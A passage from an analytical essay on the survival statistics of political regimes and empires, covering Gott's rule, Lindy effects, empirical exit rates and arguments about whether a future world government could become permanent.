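| 1/age (Gott's rule) | 50% | 6.5% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 2/age (Lindy effect in the mean) | 25% | 0.4% | 5 in a billion |
| Caves's formula, β = 1/2 | 41% | 0.2% | less than 1 in 10^111 |
| Constant, 1/60 a year | 31% | 6 in 100 million | less than 1 in 10^7,238 |

The four assumptions give roughly similar estimates for the next 70 years, but for the next thousand years the highest estimate is about a million times the lowest. So the regime's age is some guide to the coming decades, but a forecast for the coming millennia depends almost entirely on the curve we assume. Any β above zero makes the rate fall more slowly than 1/t. Permanence would need a negative β, which Caves doesn't consider.

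Gott answers the charge of ignoring evidence by saying that his rule gives a rough estimate, which better data can sharpen. When his 1993 paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule predicted with 95% confidence that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the terms of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit on terms and the chances of re-election, death and so on narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days later, within all three ranges but only one day inside the last. Gott would keep the rule for cases with no such record, like the lifespans of intelligent species. That seems fair to me, but it implies that we should use the record instead of the rule when we have one for many similar regimes.

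### Which regimes, and since when?

In 1999 Caves also tried to get Gott to bet on how long dogs would live. He listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, six of them over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined. Caves reports that all six had died by 2008 and that he would have won every bet.

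Gott answers that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to a group chosen for being oldest or youngest. I think this is correct, but it makes the rule much less useful for regimes. People who worry about permanence tend to ask about a dictatorship that has already lasted unusually long or one that has just taken power, and Gott's answer excludes both.

The rule's successes are less impressive than they look for the same reason. Gott reports that the 95% interval was right for 295 of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the paper appeared and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. But the interval's upper limit is 39 times a leader's time in power so far, which few leaders could exceed. Ord shows that if we guess in every year of each person's life that their remaining life will equal their present age, half the guesses will be too low and half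 too high, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. This holds even for human beings, who become more likely to die as they grow old. The errors balance across the whole population, even though the guess is usually far too low for a baby and far too high for a ninety-year-old.

Someone also has to choose a start date, which is especially awkward for a stagnation. Suppose an economist in 1700 regards all of recorded history, about 5,000 years, as one stagnation. Gott's rule then gives a 2% chance that it ends within a century. If a colleague thinks there was a burst of growth two centuries earlier and counts from then, the rule gives 33%.

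### Hardening and sorting

If old regimes do fall less often than young ones, there could be two reasons. Each regime might become safer as it ages, for example by learning from the crises it survives. I'll call this hardening. Or fragile regimes might fall early, leaving those that were robust all along. I'll call this sorting.

The mixture cure model in the previous section was an example of sorting in which some regimes could never fall. Sorting also happens when every regime can fall. Suppose 500 fragile regimes have a constant exit rate of 5% a year and 500 robust ones have a constant rate of 0.5%. The group's exit rate starts at 2.75%. After fifty years, about 38 of the fragile regimes and 389 of the robust ones are left, and the group's rate is 0.9%. After a century it is about 0.54%.

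The group's rate can't go below 0.5%, because that is the rate of its safest members. More generally, Ord points out that sorting can produce a lasting Lindy effect only if some members' rates come arbitrarily close to zero. If every member's rate is above some positive level, the survivors' rate eventually stops falling and the effect fades.

A smoother spread of exit rates gives a simple formula. Let the members' constant rates, λ, follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1)·exp(−bλ), where a and b are positive numbers, and its average is a/b. A regime with rate λ has a chance exp(−λt) of surviving t years, so among the survivors the density of rates is proportional to

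λ^(a−1)·exp(−bλ)·exp(−λt) = λ^(a−1)·exp(−(b + t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. Its average, which is the group's exit rate after t years, is therefore

h(t) = a/(b + t)

With a = 1 and b = 50, this is 1/(50 + t), one of the rates in the previous section's table. Each regime's own rate fell from 2% towards zero in that example, while no regime's rate changes in this one, yet the two groups have identical survival curves. We couldn't tell which group we were looking at even from a complete record of how long every regime lasted. To tell hardening from sorting, Ord says, we would have to inspect each object closely or run the same one many times. Historians can inspect regimes closely to some extent, but they can't rerun them.

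A group's exit rate can fall even while every member's rate rises, because the members whose rates rise fastest tend to end first. Suppose each regime's exit rate rises in proportion to its age, but much more slowly for some regimes than for others. Ord shows that if the speeds of increase are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the group's exit rate eventually falls like 2/t, where t is age. Once the group's rate is falling, a randomly chosen older regime is less likely to end soon than a randomly chosen younger one, even though its own exit rate is higher than it was in its youth. If each regime's rate instead rises exponentially with age, as the human death rate does in old age, the Lindy effect disappears.

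Taleb has suggested another mechanism, which fits neither description neatly. Each regime has an underlying strength that wanders up and down at random, and it falls when its strength hits zero. The survivors at any time tend to be those whose strength has wandered upwards, so they are stronger than they were, but age did not strengthen them. Once regimes are old enough, the median survivor lasts for another three times its present age, a stronger Lindy effect than Gott's. All of these regimes still fall in the end, because an unbiased random walk is certain to reach zero. Some would never fall if strength drifted upwards on average, however slowly, but that drift would be a form of hardening.

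The political evidence Gott cites fits any of these explanations. He quotes Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already in power predicted a leader's remaining time better than any other variable they examined. Leaders might strengthen their hold on power over the years, or weak leaders might lose power early.

Hardening could in principle make a regime's total hazard finite, which would give it some chance of lasting forever. Sorting can't do this, because if every regime in a group is certain to fall eventually, the proportion still standing goes to zero whatever the mix of regimes. Sorting can reveal permanent regimes only if the group included them from the beginning.

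### Updating on survival

When we watch a single regime, we start out unsure of its exit rate, and each year it survives is evidence against the higher rates. Ord describes this as a change in the observer, not in the object.

Laplace worked out an early example in 1814. If we start by treating every possible yearly chance of exit as equally likely, then after n years of survival the chance of exit in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For a 70-year-old regime, that is 1/72, or about 1.4%, almost the same as Gott's rule gives. Under Laplace's assumption, the estimated chance of exit falls with each year the regime survives, but the chance we give to permanence stays at zero.

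To get any other result, we have to start with some belief in permanence. Suppose we have a 1% credence that a regime is permanent, with an exit rate of exactly zero, and a 99% credence that its exit rate is 1% a year. Out of 10,000 such cases, 100 would be permanent and 9,900 would not. After 500 years, all 100 permanent regimes would remain, along with 9,900 × 0.99^500, or about 65, of the others. Our credence that a surviving regime is permanent should then be 100/165, or about 61%.

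| Years survived | Credence in permanence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 700 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

Nearly all the strength of this apparent evidence for permanence comes from what we assumed. We put 1% on a rate of exactly zero. If we had put it on a rate of one in a million a year instead, 500 years of survival would still have raised it to 61%, but the regime would have no chance of lasting forever. If we had split the 1% evenly between the two rates, their probabilities would still be within a twentieth of a percent of each other after 500 years. Survival would have to continue for something like a million years to start separating them. And if we had put no weight on zero, or on any other pattern with a finite total hazard, no length of survival could have given permanence a probability above zero.

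It is unclear how much prior probability to give an exit rate of exactly zero. Someone with no particular reason to single out zero might give it none, because it is a single point at the end of a continuous range. But then nothing the regime did could ever persuade them that its exit rate was zero, which is a lot of confidence to have about a kind of regime that nobody has seen. I would base the probability on an account of how a regime could get its exit rate to zero, not on the regime's age.

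We also assumed that the only alternative to permanence was an exit rate of exactly 1% a year. Suppose we instead spread the 99% over a range of constant rates, using the gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 100. The average rate is still 1% a year, but some of the possible rates are now so low that a regime could easily last 500 years. One sixth of the non-permanent cases survive that long, so our credence in permanence reaches only 5.7%. It takes about 9,800 years to reach 50%, compared with about 460 in the original example. I think the spread is more reasonable, since nobody knows a regime's exit rate to within a factor of two.

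Long survival is weaker evidence for a regime that becomes permanent by hardening than for one that was permanent from the start, because a hardening regime is likely to end in its early years. Suppose we give the 1% prior probability to a regime whose exit rate starts at 2% a year and halves every century, and the other 99% to a constant rate of 1% a year, as before. Only about 6% of these hardening regimes last 500 years. If a regime has lasted that long, we should give about 9% probability to the hardening hypothesis and about 8% to the regime never ending.

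### A regime with no age

Most fears about permanence concern a regime that doesn't exist yet, such as a world government, so there is no record of survival to use as evidence. Gott's rule gives silly answers for anything very new. For example, it gives a one-day-old government a 97.5% chance of falling within 39 days. Gott says he wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict the length of the marriage, because the guests are there to see it begin. The founding of the first world government would be a special moment in the same way, so the rule wouldn't apply then either.

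A forecast for a new regime therefore has to rely on the record of other regimes and on an account of how this one would work. If we treat it as a fresh draw from the group whose exit rate after t years is 1/(50 + t), it has a 4.8% chance of lasting a thousand years, whether the group's rate falls through hardening or through sorting. But the new regime starts at the group's initial rate of 2% a year, and belonging to the group doesn't give it the lower rate of the old survivors.

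A new regime might be able to match the survivors' low exit rate by copying them, but this depends on why they are robust. If their founders' design made them robust from the start, a new regime with the same design could be as safe as they are from its first day. If they became robust through centuries of experience, copying their constitution might provide little of that safety.

A world government would also be the only one of its kind, so there would be no group of similar regimes from which the weaker ones dropped out over time. If it survived for centuries, its subjects would have good reason to lower their estimate of its exit rate, but the rate itself would fall only if the regime became more entrenched.

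## How have the exit rates of real regimes changed with age?

Researchers have measured how long a few thousand states, empires and governments lasted, and they disagree about how the exit rate changes as a regime ages. It looks constant for ancient empires, rises over the first two centuries for pre-modern states, and falls with age for governments since the Second World War. All of these findings could be right, because a single state can outlive dozens of governments. But none of the records includes enough very old regimes to show whether the rate ever approaches zero.

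### Empires and pre-modern states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the exit rate of empires stayed constant with age. It used data compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera on 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant exit rate produces. The average lifetime was about 220 years, which implies an exit rate of about 0.45% a year.

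Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. He found the same shape with a longer average lifetime of 298 years, which implies an exit rate of about 0.34% a year. If the rate were constant, the standard deviation of the lifetimes should equal the mean, and the median should be about 69% of the mean, or 207 years. The actual figures were 310 and 210 years. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, gave a p-value of 0.71. As Ciliberti notes, a high p-value doesn't prove that the lifetimes are exponential. The p-value may also be too high, because the standard test assumes that the curve was chosen without using the data, but he set the curve's average equal to the data's.

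At Ciliberti's rate, 3.5% of empires should last a thousand years, or about six out of 168, and the five longest-lived in his data all did. The same rate gives an expected 0.2 empires lasting two thousand years, but the data contain two that lasted about that long, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India. The exit rate may fall at very great ages. The difference could also come from how states are defined, since counting Elam as one state for two millennia is a judgement. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) excludes Elam, along with 29 other polities whose dates or statehood were too doubtful.

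The main evidence against a constant rate is a study of 324 pre-modern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). They used the methods that medical researchers apply to the risk of death in ageing people. In an interview for Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer explains that a state's risk of ending rises for about its first 200 years and then levels off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) adds that the researchers found the same pattern in a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 polities. States therefore age less drastically than people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years.

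Scheffer and his colleagues suspect that states lose resilience as inequality grows, elites fight one another and the land wears out. One of their examples is the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, which went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. If a pattern like this is typical, a state's risk of ending rises with age. If it continued indefinitely, the exit rate would also stay above some positive minimum, so a state would have no chance of lasting forever.

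It isn't clear why the two kinds of study disagree. A bigger sample can't be the whole explanation, because the exit rate of Ciliberti's empires also seems not to change with age. If it had started low and climbed to a plateau, the standard deviation of their lifetimes would have been smaller than the mean, but it was slightly larger, though the two very long-lived entries push it up. Gaps in the records may account for some of the rise that Scheffer found. A kingdom that collapsed after eight years in 1500 BCE is much less likely to appear in a modern database than one that lasted three centuries. When short-lived states are missing, the exit rate in the first decades looks lower than it was, so the rate seems to rise with age.

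The 324 states come from Kemp's database, whose full version has more than 440. Kemp calls its dates rough. The year 1177 BCE, for instance, stands for the collapse of the whole network of Bronze Age states, which took decades. A "termination" can be the loss of political, economic and social institutions together, a new dynasty, or a change like Rome's from republic to empire. Many of these events would have brought no relief to a regime's subjects. Kemp also mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lengths followed a power law, which implies a falling exit rate, but 22 dynasties are very few for distinguishing a power law from other curves.

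Arbesman compares his empires with companies and biological species, which show similar patterns. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The Mortality of Companies*, found that publicly traded North American companies disappeared at a constant rate whatever their age, with a half-life of about ten years. The biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that a species' chance of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has existed. He explained this with the "Red Queen" hypothesis, in which a species has to keep adapting to hold its place because its competitors are adapting too. Later tests of Van Valen's claim have had mixed results. Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), for example, found that young genera of marine animals were more likely to go extinct than old ones. Ciliberti offers the Red Queen as a reason long experience doesn't protect an empire. Even if he is right about empires, his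 explanation gives no reason to expect a constant exit rate for a world government, which would have no rivals to keep up with.

### Governments since the French Revolution

Political scientists usually define a regime by the rules that decide who can lead a country, or by the group that rules it. On either definition, regimes end much more often than states do.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents the largest dataset, which covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other polities from 1789 to 2016. The paper defines a breakdown as a substantial change in the formal or informal rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. The most common breakdowns are coups and incumbent-guided transformations.

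Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, use a similar definition but set a higher threshold for a change of regime. They treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime under two shahs. Djuve and colleagues divide the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, and count the ten weeks between the Shah's flight and the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. For the countries and years in both datasets, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. The average exit rate is therefore roughly twice as high in Djuve and colleagues' data, although the history is the same.

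Using a proxy for regime change can distort the exit rate just as much. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. Counting only democratisation as an exit overestimates their survival by 100%, because more than half of the autocracies that broke down gave way to another autocracy. The second figure matters to anyone who fears permanent oppression, because dictatorships fall at about twice the rate at which democracies replace them.

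Buchheim and Ulbricht (2018), in *Dynamics of Political Systems*, start from the regimes of Geddes and her co-authors and measure how the exit rate changes with age. They have 485 regimes in 155 countries between 1946 and 2010. The overall exit rate is 3.8% a year, which would mean an average duration of about 26 years if it stayed constant. More than half of the exits are revolts, a category that includes coups and power struggles as well as popular uprisings, and a fifth are democratic reforms. Foreign powers imposed only 5% of the changes. Removing those from the count would bring the rate down from 3.8% to 3.6%, so a world government would gain less than one might expect from having nobody left to invade it. (Foreign money and foreign examples may still have helped some of the revolts.)

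The exit rate of regimes falls with age. A new regime is about three times as likely to fall to a revolt as one that has lasted more than ten years, and four to six times as likely to reform as one that has lasted more than five. The curves stop at age 25, so they don't show whether the rate keeps falling after that or levels off above zero.

Sorting could explain part of the decline, since exit rates differ widely between kinds of regime. Full democracies have about a fifth of the exit rate of the most autocratic regimes, while regimes in between have up to four times the autocratic rate. *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (Knutsen and Nygård, 2015) also finds that semi-democracies are less durable than either extreme. But Buchheim and Ulbricht still find the decline when they control for region and for how democratic a regime is, so any remaining sorting must involve other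 differences between regimes.

Some of the apparent effect of age may also be due to the historical period. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes broke down unusually often from the start of the First World War until a few years after the Cold War, and that the breakdown rate has risen and fallen in cycles rather than following a steady trend. Dozens of countries became independent in the 1950s and 1960s, so their regimes were young when breakdowns were common. By the time breakdowns became less common in the 1990s, the surviving regimes were decades old.

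Durability also varies among types of autocracy. Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, sorted the autocracies of 1946 to 2009 into six types and found that ruling monarchies and communist regimes lasted longest. This held after they controlled for wealth, growth, dependence on natural resources, ethnic divisions, repression and the buying-off of opponents. They argue that both types have a narrow elite whose members depend on the regime for their positions. An aristocrat loses his birthright if the monarchy falls, and a party official loses his career whether or not he still believes in communism, while a general can return to his barracks. The result holds even though most communist regimes collapsed during the period, but it concerns average durability and doesn't show that either type becomes safer with age.

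There is also some evidence that the rate rises again later. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, finds that in some countries the failure rate is high at first, then flat, then rises as governments lose legitimacy. More than 70% of the countries with this U-shaped curve scored "serious" to "extreme" on an index of state fragility. Other African countries had differently shaped curves.

Except for the modern regimes, the rates in the table come from converting an average lifetime or a half-life into a yearly chance. The last row covers individual rulers. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, even though the emperors were ageing.

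| What ends | Exit rate | Change with age |
|---|---|---|
| Empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE (Arbesman) | 0.45% a year | none |
| Empires, last 5,000 years (Ciliberti) | 0.34% a year | none |
| Pre-modern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | about 0.5% a year | rises for two centuries, then level |
| Regimes, 1946 to 2010 (Buchheim and Ulbricht) | 3.8% a year | falls in the first ten years |
| Reigns of Chinese emperors (Haywood and colleagues) | 6.9% a year | none |

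Some researchers assume that a regime's age doesn't affect its chance of ending. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, models countries from 1800 to 2018 as moving between types of regime, with probabilities that depend only on their current type. His model predicts that in the long run about 46% of countries will be full democracies, though individual countries would keep joining and leaving that group. A model like this can be useful for forecasting the mix of regimes in the world, but it can't show whether regimes become more durable with age, because it assumes that they don't.

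### Regimes that haven't ended yet

About 150 of the 485 post-war regimes were still in power when the record stopped in 2010, so their lifetimes are censored. A study that leaves such cases out will underestimate how long regimes last. If a thousand regimes all began in 1946 with a constant exit rate of 2% a year, around 270 would still be in power 65 years later. The other 730 would have lasted 26 years on average, which is about half the true average for all thousand.

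The standard remedy is to calculate the rate separately for each age, by dividing the number of regimes that ended at that age by the number that reached it under observation. A regime that is 40 years old when the record ends then counts as a survivor at every age up to 40 and drops out of the calculation afterwards. Buchheim and Ulbricht use a method like this. Scheffer instead excluded recent states, partly because they still exist. That isn't a good reason by itself, since survival analysis can include states that haven't ended. He also thinks modern states behave too differently from ancient ones to belong in the same sample, which is a better reason.

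No remedy can provide data on ages that nobody has observed. A regime founded in 1946 could be at most 64 years old when the data ended, and the estimate for the highest ages always depends on the few regimes that survived that long.

### When survival persuades the opposition

Buchheim and Ulbricht also have a theory of why the exit rate falls. In their model, a country consists of insiders, who hold political power, and outsiders, who don't. A revolt succeeds with probability

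p = θ·h(s)

where s is the share of the population that joins, h(s) increases with s, and θ measures how vulnerable the regime is at that moment. The insiders know θ but the outsiders have to guess it from the regime's history.

Outsiders suffer if they join a revolt that fails, so they join only if they think it has a decent chance. Vulnerable regimes tend to fall or reform. If a regime has done neither for twenty years, outsiders reasonably conclude that it is probably strong. Fewer of them join the next revolt, which makes it less likely to succeed, and the regime's survival then convinces even more people that it is strong. The insiders might try to appease their opponents with a small reform, but this tends to backfire because it looks like weakness, so they often prefer to change nothing and risk a revolt.

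A much cruder version of the model shows roughly how fast this can lower the exit rate. In it, a regime is either strong or weak, and outsiders initially think the two are equally likely. A strong regime never falls, while a weak one's chance of falling each year is 20% times the outsiders' current probability that it is weak. They update that probability by Bayes' rule after each year the regime survives.

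| Age of a weak regime | Chance of falling in the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 years | 6% |
| 50 years | 2% |
| 100 years | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% |

The regime is as weak in its thousandth year as in its first, and only its reputation has changed. From about the fiftieth year, its exit rate is close to one divided by its age. This is the borderline case from the earlier discussion of total hazard, in which the regime is certain to fall but its expected duration is infinite. If something exposed its weakness after a thousand years, the exit rate would jump from 0.1% to 20%.

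A small change to these assumptions produces permanent regimes. Suppose that nobody revolts once outsiders think the probability that the regime is weak is below 10%. Without revolts, outsiders learn nothing more, so their opinion never changes. About one in nine weak regimes would last long enough to reach this point and would be safe from then on.

In Buchheim and Ulbricht's own model, by contrast, a regime's vulnerability keeps changing, so a strong regime can become a weak one, and some outsiders have so little to lose that they will support even a revolt that is unlikely to succeed. *Dynamics of Political Systems* (Buchheim and Ulbricht 2015), the earlier version of the paper, concludes that mature regimes are bound to fall to a revolt eventually. The new regime starts with a reputation for weakness, which makes further upheavals likely, so exits come in bursts.

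The model reproduces the measured decline in exit rates well. But the parameters in the 2018 version were chosen to match features of the same data, so a good fit was partly expected, and according to the 2015 version, the data can't identify what causes transitions. Surveys of what people under old dictatorships believe about their rulers' strength would be a better test, but honest answers might be hard to get.

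### How low could the rate be if nothing has ended?

Some kinds of regime have never been seen to fall. Statisticians have a quick way of working out how much this proves, called the rule of three. If the exit rate is p a year, the chance of seeing no exits in n regime-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A record of 300 regime-years without an exit is compatible with an exit rate as high as 1% a year. At that rate, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no exits. Any lower rate, including zero, fits the record better, but we can't tell from the record whether the rate is zero or just low.

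Historical records are much too short to show that an exit rate is very low. We would need three million regime-years with no exits to put an upper limit of one in a million a year on the rate. The largest dataset covers 197 polities from 1789 to 2016, which would give only about 45,000 regime-years even if every polity had existed throughout. If no regime had fallen in all that time, the exit rate could still have been as high as 0.007% a year, which corresponds to an average duration of 15,000 years.

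This limits what Svolik's study of democracies can show. His 2008 article uses the mixture cure model described earlier, with consolidated democracies as the immune group. A democracy that collapsed can't have been consolidated, but one that is still standing could belong to either group. If democracies collapsed often when young and hardly ever when old, the best fit puts a large share of them in the consolidated group.

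Svolik found that a large number of existing democracies were probably consolidated. Economic development, the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before affected whether a democracy consolidated. Recessions affected when an unconsolidated democracy would collapse, but the other three factors did not. An ordinary survival model doesn't separate consolidated democracies from unconsolidated ones, so it would not have shown this difference. It would also have underestimated the danger to young democracies and overestimated the danger to old ones.

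The model assumes that the consolidated group has zero risk, but the data can't confirm this. Suppose thirty democracies have each gone fifty years without a reversal. That makes 1,500 regime-years, so by the rule of three their exit rate could be as high as 0.2% a year. At that rate, a democracy has a 90% chance of lasting another fifty years, so assuming zero risk is good enough for most political science, but it has only a 14% chance of lasting another thousand.

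### The communist regimes in 1979 and 1989

In her 1979 essay *Dictatorships and Double Standards*, the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick, later the American ambassador to the United Nations, pointed out that right-wing autocracies sometimes turned into democracies but that no communist country ever had. She saw nothing in the century's history to suggest that one would. This is a rare case in which a claim about durability, based on a record with no exits, could be tested soon after it was made.

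Kailitz and Stockemer count a country as communist if it officially claims to be communist or socialist and a Leninist party rules it, bans the opposition and controls society and the economy. Fourteen long-lived regimes that roughly fit this description had begun by 1960: the Soviet Union (1917), Mongolia (1924), Albania (1944), Yugoslavia (1945), Bulgaria (1946), Poland and Romania (1947), Czechoslovakia and North Korea (1948), China, East Germany and Hungary (1949), North Vietnam (1954) and Cuba (1959). These start dates are conventional, and moving them by a year or two makes little difference. By 1979 the regimes had accumulated about 480 regime-years without an exit.

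The rule of three gives a ceiling on the exit rate of 3/480, or about 0.6% a year. Kirkpatrick's evidence therefore showed that these regimes were sturdier than the average post-war regime, which had an exit rate of 3.8% a year. But the record was also consistent with a rate of 0.6% a year, at which a regime has only about a 50% chance of lasting another 110 years and about a 0.2% chance of lasting a thousand.

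The count also makes the regimes look slightly more durable than they were, because it starts from a list of the ones that lasted. Communists first took power in Hungary in 1919 and lost it after four and a half months. Including that regime gives one exit instead of none and raises the ceiling on the exit rate to 1% a year. Kirkpatrick could fairly have replied that Hungary didn't become a democracy in 1919, but in that case she was measuring transitions to democracy, not the fall of communist regimes.

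By the end of 1988, the fourteen regimes had added another 126 regime-years without an exit, and the ceiling had fallen to 0.5%. Between 1989 and 1991, ten of the fourteen lost their monopoly on power. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Cuba kept theirs. The average exit rate from 1917 to 1991 was about 1.6% a year, two and a half times the ceiling calculated from the record up to 1979.

If the regimes had been independent, each with an exit rate at the 1979 ceiling, the chance of ten or more falling within three years would have been about one in 200 trillion. The rule of three assumes independence, and these regimes weren't independent. The Soviet Union had imposed several of them by military occupation and had sent troops to keep communists in power in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Moscow made clear in 1989 that it wouldn't send troops again, people across Eastern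 Europe learned at about the same time that their governments were weaker than they looked. In Buchheim and Ulbricht's terms, the regimes lost in a few months a reputation they had built over forty years.

A more cautious analyst in 1979 could have treated the Soviet Union and its seven satellites (including Mongolia) as a single case. That would have cut the record from 480 regime-years to 237 and doubled the ceiling to 1.3% a year. If one shock could have brought down every communist regime in the world, there was only one case, with 62 years of history, and the ceiling was nearly 5%. Likewise, the states that fell together at the end of the Bronze Age are several entries in a database but may be only one piece of evidence about how often states fall.

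Only the years after 1991 give us much evidence about the four surviving regimes, because we selected them for having survived until then. By the end of 2024, they had lasted another 132 regime-years without an exit. Even if we treat them as independent, the upper bound on their exit rate is 2.3% a year, which is higher than the average rate for the original group of fourteen.

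## What could make the exit rate keep falling?

People who think a future regime could last indefinitely usually accept the historical record, but they argue that past regimes fell from a few identifiable causes and that technology could let rulers remove them one at a time. The argument is easier to test if we split the exit rate into a separate rate for each cause.

### Adding up the causes

Take an invented regime that faces coups at a rate of 1.0% a year, botched successions at 0.6%, foreign invasion at 0.3%, new ideas that undermine its ideology at 0.08%, and everything else at 0.02%. If each exit has one cause, the rates add up to 2% a year, and the regime lasts 50 years on average. Suppose the rulers then remove the causes one by one, starting with the largest.

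| Causes removed | Exit rate left | Mean duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% a year | 50 years | 2 in a billion |
| Coups | 1% | 100 years | 1 in 23,000 |
| Coups and successions | 0.4% | 250 years | 1.8% |
| Coups, successions and invasion | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| All but "everything else" | 0.02% | 5,000 years | 82% |

Even if the rulers eliminate the other four causes, the one they leave untouched limits the regime to an average of 5,000 years. Removing that cause first would raise the mean only from 50 years to 50.5, while removing it after the other four would make the mean infinite.

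The cause of collapse that ends up mattering most is also the hardest to find in the historical record. Of a hundred regimes like this one, about fifty would fall to coups and one to "everything else". A historian could explain the other 99 collapses and still miss the cause that determines whether a fortified regime lasts for 5,000 years or for much longer.

Imperfect remedies also leave some risk. If a remedy stops 99% of coups, the other 1% still add 0.01% a year to the exit rate, half as much as "everything else". Strict permanence would require the hazard from every cause, including the risk that remedies leave, to add up to a finite total over all future time.

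The table also assumes that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged. But a remedy for one cause can weaken or strengthen another, or create a new one.

### Which causes, and who says they can go?

In the Forethought text on AGI and lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have destabilised states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They say the list isn't meant to be exhaustive. They use it to argue that past instability is weak evidence about a future without these causes. That seems right, but an incomplete list can't show how low the exit rate would get.

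Holden Karnofsky, who has argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, also lists natural events, governments' limited ability to monitor their own societies, and the fact that most modern governments want to improve things instead of freezing them. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He still considers stability for billions of years a real possibility, but says he is far from confident in the reasoning. He also thinks that most of his case for the century's importance would hold without it.

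The philosopher William MacAskill is more confident. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that history's constant change doesn't mean the future will keep changing too, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. He thinks the main drivers of change are likely to stop, because rulers will gain more control over the future and face fewer disruptions.

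The analogy holds only if the disruptions die away. If random knocks of every size keep coming, a ball will eventually leave even a deep valley, though it may take an extremely long time. So the analogy can't replace examining each cause.

### Foreign armies and foreign examples

80,000 Hours points out that Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge all suffered military defeat. Foreign powers imposed only 5% of the regime changes in Buchheim and Ulbricht's post-war data, so war may be a much bigger danger to totalitarian regimes than to regimes in general. But these four regimes attacked their neighbours, and a more cautious dictatorship might face less risk of military defeat.

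Foreign countries can also undermine a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he writes that a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it, but as long as it has rivals, it must either expose potential successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. Without foreign countries, the succession risk would therefore fall too, so the total exit rate would fall by more than the rate of invasion.

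The same applies to a stagnation. Finnveden and his co-authors mention Japan, which almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated but couldn't control what other countries invented. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped outsiders.

The proposed remedy is a world government. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that the absence of one so far is weak evidence against it, because it hasn't been technologically feasible for long. Nobody has observed how long one would last, and the nearest historical cases are ambiguous. In a comment on the original version of Caplan's post (Econlib, 2005), Tim Worstall suggested that some totalitarian states had survived for very long periods without outside pressure, and gave Egypt as an example lasting thousands of years. Egyptian kingship did last that long, but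 historians divide it into about thirty dynasties, some of them foreign, with periods of civil war, and individual ruling houses typically lasted a century or so.

A world government would also turn some foreign dangers into domestic ones. A general who commands the army of a distant province could rebel, perhaps with the same people and weapons a foreign king would have used to invade. The total exit rate would therefore fall by less than the hazard that foreign threats had contributed.

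Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside. He suggests three ways this competition might end: whoever first develops advanced AI gains an overwhelming lead, the major powers agree to divide up space and leave one another alone, or settlements in space turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

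MacAskill develops the last of these possibilities. Past periods of "defense-dominance", such as those of castles and trenches, made holding territory much easier than taking it, but they ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. He thinks advanced technology might make such a period permanent, in which case a regime could last without ruling the world. It would also escape Caplan's dilemma, because a country that nobody can invade could shut out foreign ideas altogether and fall behind without risking conquest.

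Lasting competition could also produce a predictable result. Karnofsky describes a future in which no government is secure, but constant rivalry fills the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings. Each regime would have a high exit rate, but the rivalry among them might last indefinitely.

### Ageing and succession

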